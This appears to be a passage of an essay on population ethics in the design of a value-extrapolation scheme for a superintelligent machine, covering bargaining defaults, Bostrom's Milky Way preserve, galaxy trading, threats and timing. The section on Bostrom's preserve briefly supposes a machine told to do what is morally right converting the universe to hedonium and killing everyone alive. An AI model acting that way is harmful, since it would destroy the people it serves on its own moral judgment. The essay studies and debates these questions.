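| Default | Who gains bargaining power | Result |
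|---|---|---|
| Nobody new is born | Person-affecting view | Small |
| Ten generations of 10 billion | Critical-level view | Medium |
| Random dictator | Any view whose favourite future is terrible for others | Equal chances of Small, Medium and Large |
| Shutdown | Total view | 91% chance of Medium, 9% chance of Large |

When the default is either version of the present population, one view considers it the best of the three futures and can veto any change. After a shutdown, the total view can expect much of what it values even without an agreement. The resulting bargain is better for the total view, and worse for the person-affecting view, than the bargain under any other default in the table.

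This depends on what would happen if the machine did not intervene. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives one reason to expect growth. People who care about the distant future tend to save more and may choose to have more children, so people with their values could come to control most resources. They need not be altruists, however, and some may want to build ever more shrines to themselves.

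*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Thomas Cederborg, 2023) identifies a worse problem with the random dictator. In its example, a few fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve the greatest possible punishment. Delegates must bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, so the heretics' delegates will agree to a lesser punishment to remove the tiny chance of the greatest one. That lesser punishment can be appalling if the machine could devise a far worse one.

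Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023. Suppose 99 per cent of people want a future worth 1 to them, and 1 per cent want to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Choosing a dictator at random is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the majority. An empty future is worth 0, so the majority would do better to give the 1 per cent the entire future in return for a promise to harm nobody. Yudkowsky concluded that an extrapolation scheme must not start from a random dictator, and added that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not fit to build such a scheme.

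Population ethics can produce the same result without any malice. Suppose the critical-level view has 70 per cent of the seats and the total view has 30 per cent. On the critical-level view, Medium is worth 2,000 billion and Large is worth −5,000 billion, so the lottery is worth 1,400 − 1,500, or −100 billion. The critical-level delegates would prefer a world in which nobody ever lives to this lottery, despite their majority.

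Cederborg proposes ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the machine acting on it. This removes the fanatics' threat against living heretics. It does not settle disputes about creating people, because someone who does not exist yet is not on the list and cannot approve of anything. Supporters of the total view could say that their wish to create her expresses concern for her, and critical-level delegates could say the same of their wish to spare her a mediocre life.

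There may be no neutral default. The commenter beneath the Arbital article asks what a person who woke up as dictator of the world should do to avoid wronging anyone. People would have fair complaints whether she divided all resources equally or left everything as it is. A veto for living people does the least damage when the scheme can divide resources, because supporters of the other views can then gain their consent by giving them a small share.

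### Bostrom's preserve

Bostrom suggested such a division in *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing a machine told to do whatever is morally right. If morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, which would probably kill everyone alive. Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish and develop for billions of years, and still have about a hundred billion other galaxies turned into hedonium.

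Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes this passage and objects to Bostrom's claim that the choice is consistent with giving morality great weight. He argues that the other galaxies are the same either way, so the comparison should depend only on the Milky Way, which might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Similarly, a murderer cannot defend himself by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doubts that morality could support it.

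If the pleasure-maximising theory is true, Haggstrom seems to be right. But fractions matter to an agent who is unsure of the theory and follows the Nash rule, which compares proportional changes in each theory's gain. If gains are measured from an empty universe, the preserve reduces that theory's gain by one part in 100 billion. An agent with equal credence in a person-affecting view should create the preserve if it raises that view's gain by a larger fraction, and saving everyone alive would raise it by far more.

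MEC compares absolute amounts, as Haggstrom does. If each being counts equally, the preserve displaces about 10³⁵ beings for every person now alive, so the agent would need about 10³⁵ times as much credence in the person-affecting view as in its rival to choose the preserve. She might still keep a much smaller reserve for living people. Bostrom's proposal is therefore easier to defend as a bargain between rival views than as a concession by someone who knows which view is correct.

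### Trading galaxies

*Convergence and Compromise* develops a similar idea for groups of people. If most people have common-sense values and a minority holds the total view, the majority could turn the Milky Way into its own utopia while the minority settles every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, even if few people held the total view at the start.

A trade of this kind works because the groups value different things. Forethought lists several such differences that could last in a very advanced society. Some groups may care about our solar system in particular, some may want resources soon, and some may be more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens could already have settled. Two groups can also share resources. If one wants people to be happy and the other wants them to be wise, they could create people who are both.

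Two groups gain much less from trade when both always want more of the same resources. Forethought illustrates this with Annie and Bob, who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie could make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, even though Bob's views seem much closer to hers. Two supporters of the total view might also gain little from trade if they disagree about which experiences count as happiness, because each would want every distant galaxy for a different kind of mind. By comparison, the total and critical-level views are easy to reconcile, since both value large populations with high welfare.

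Simply handing out galaxies might also waste much of their value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Suppose she values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at 0.001, whoever owns it. Acting alone, she chooses the simulations. If all million owners switched to happy civilisations, the result would be worth 1,000 to each of them. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would be good to get better at coordinating and to spread power fairly widely, which increases the possible gains from trade.

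It is less clear how trade would help with a disagreement about who should be in charge. The Effective Altruism Forum's *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, from April 2026, contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for a "worthy successor" with radically different values. The thread raises a possible compromise in the form of a human preserve, which might satisfy both groups, but only if the successors could never take it back.

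### Threats

A party could try to get better terms by threatening to do something it doesn't want for its own sake. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob ends up worse off whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have.

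Executed threats are worse still. Suppose a galaxy of misery is as bad as 100 galaxies of happiness are good. If executed threats fill 1 per cent of all galaxies with misery, they more than cancel the value of the rest. If some threats are carried out, Forethought expects a mostly great future only on views that put an upper limit on value, let good and bad offset each other, and do not give bad things much extra weight. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices.

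A scheme that models people's minds could calculate the default from their real aims, which would remove the threat from Alice. It would not remove the threat from Cederborg's fanatics, who are sincere, so the scheme would also need a rule against some sincere preferences. The designers would have to write that rule carefully, because critical-level delegates might try to use it against the total view's plans for huge populations with mediocre lives.

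### Giving false views a share

If one view is correct, every concession to its rivals makes the future worse. The loss is small when supporters of the rival views are easy to satisfy, but large when they want as much as they can get. In that case, supporters of the correct view who controlled a tenth of the galaxies and had nothing to trade would achieve about a tenth of the possible value. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised this figure only to between 5 and 10 per cent.

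With a fixed exchange rate between the views, MEC would put each galaxy to the use with the highest expected value instead of giving every view a share. Threats that depend on a bargaining default would not affect it, although a credible threat could still change the expected value of an option. A superintelligent machine might be better than a philosopher at finding the right exchange rate, if there is one.

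The main risk is that one mistaken exchange rate between moral views could determine how the whole universe is used. Someone who otherwise follows MEC could guard against this by setting aside a small fraction of all resources for easily satisfied views, as Forethought recommends.

### Bad lives in somebody else's galaxy

A view that gives priority to preventing suffering may gain nothing from a galaxy of its own. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and each would contain 1,000 miserable lives if people settled it without precautions. If the suffering-focused view gets 50 galaxies and leaves them empty, the other 50 still contain 50,000 miserable lives. It could instead give its galaxies to the total view in return for precautions everywhere. If these precautions reduce the happiness in each galaxy by 2 per cent and prevent 99 per cent of the misery, the total view gets the value of 98 galaxies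 instead of 50, and only 1,000 miserable lives remain.

Most parties have reasons to support such a deal. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* predicts that any policy with broad support would include measures against the mass production of misery, since people can thrive without it. Some asymmetric views may even favour creating many happy people. The paper mentions versions that require the future's total welfare to be positive without requiring us to fill the future with happiness, so happy lives must outweigh any miserable ones.

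No deal satisfies people who think that creating even one miserable life is wrong, whatever the benefits. Giving them a veto would probably rule out settling space at all. Without a veto, the scheme does something they consider absolutely wrong. Bargaining can then reduce the number of miserable lives, but they would have good reason to say that they never agreed to the result.

### Settling the question now or later

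Designers who find all these choices too risky could postpone them. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, another essay in the same series as *Convergence and Compromise* argues that actions this century could predictably affect the value of the far future. A bad settlement might therefore last a very long time. Population ethics also seems a poor subject to settle early. As Forethought notes, many groups won better treatment by protesting and organising, but people who might never exist cannot campaign for a larger population.

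More reflection may not produce agreement. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. If there are no objective moral facts, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same critical level. If there are such facts, people may find the true view so strange that they refuse to act on it. Reflection could still correct factual mistakes and reveal better trades, so a delay may be worthwhile even if nobody changes sides.

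Timing also changes the bargain. Someone with an ordinary income might gladly trade her claim to distant galaxies for a long and comfortable life. Once she is very rich, she has the comfortable life anyway and may want the galaxies too. Forethought makes this point about Nash bargaining in general. This suggests that supporters of the total view would get better terms early, before most people had thought much about what they were giving up.

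One response is to agree on the procedure now and leave the result open. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experimental method. They can accept the method more easily before anyone knows the answer. The scheme could then settle a small region, keep the rest in reserve and reopen the bargaining after more reflection. The electorate would stay the same, so no group could gain seats by increasing its numbers.

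The living would still need protection that no later bargain could remove. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that once vast numbers of digital minds exist, person-affecting reasons no longer count against them, and a simple utilitarian would give them everything. The designers might reasonably make a small preserve for the living permanent and leave the use of all other galaxies open to revision.
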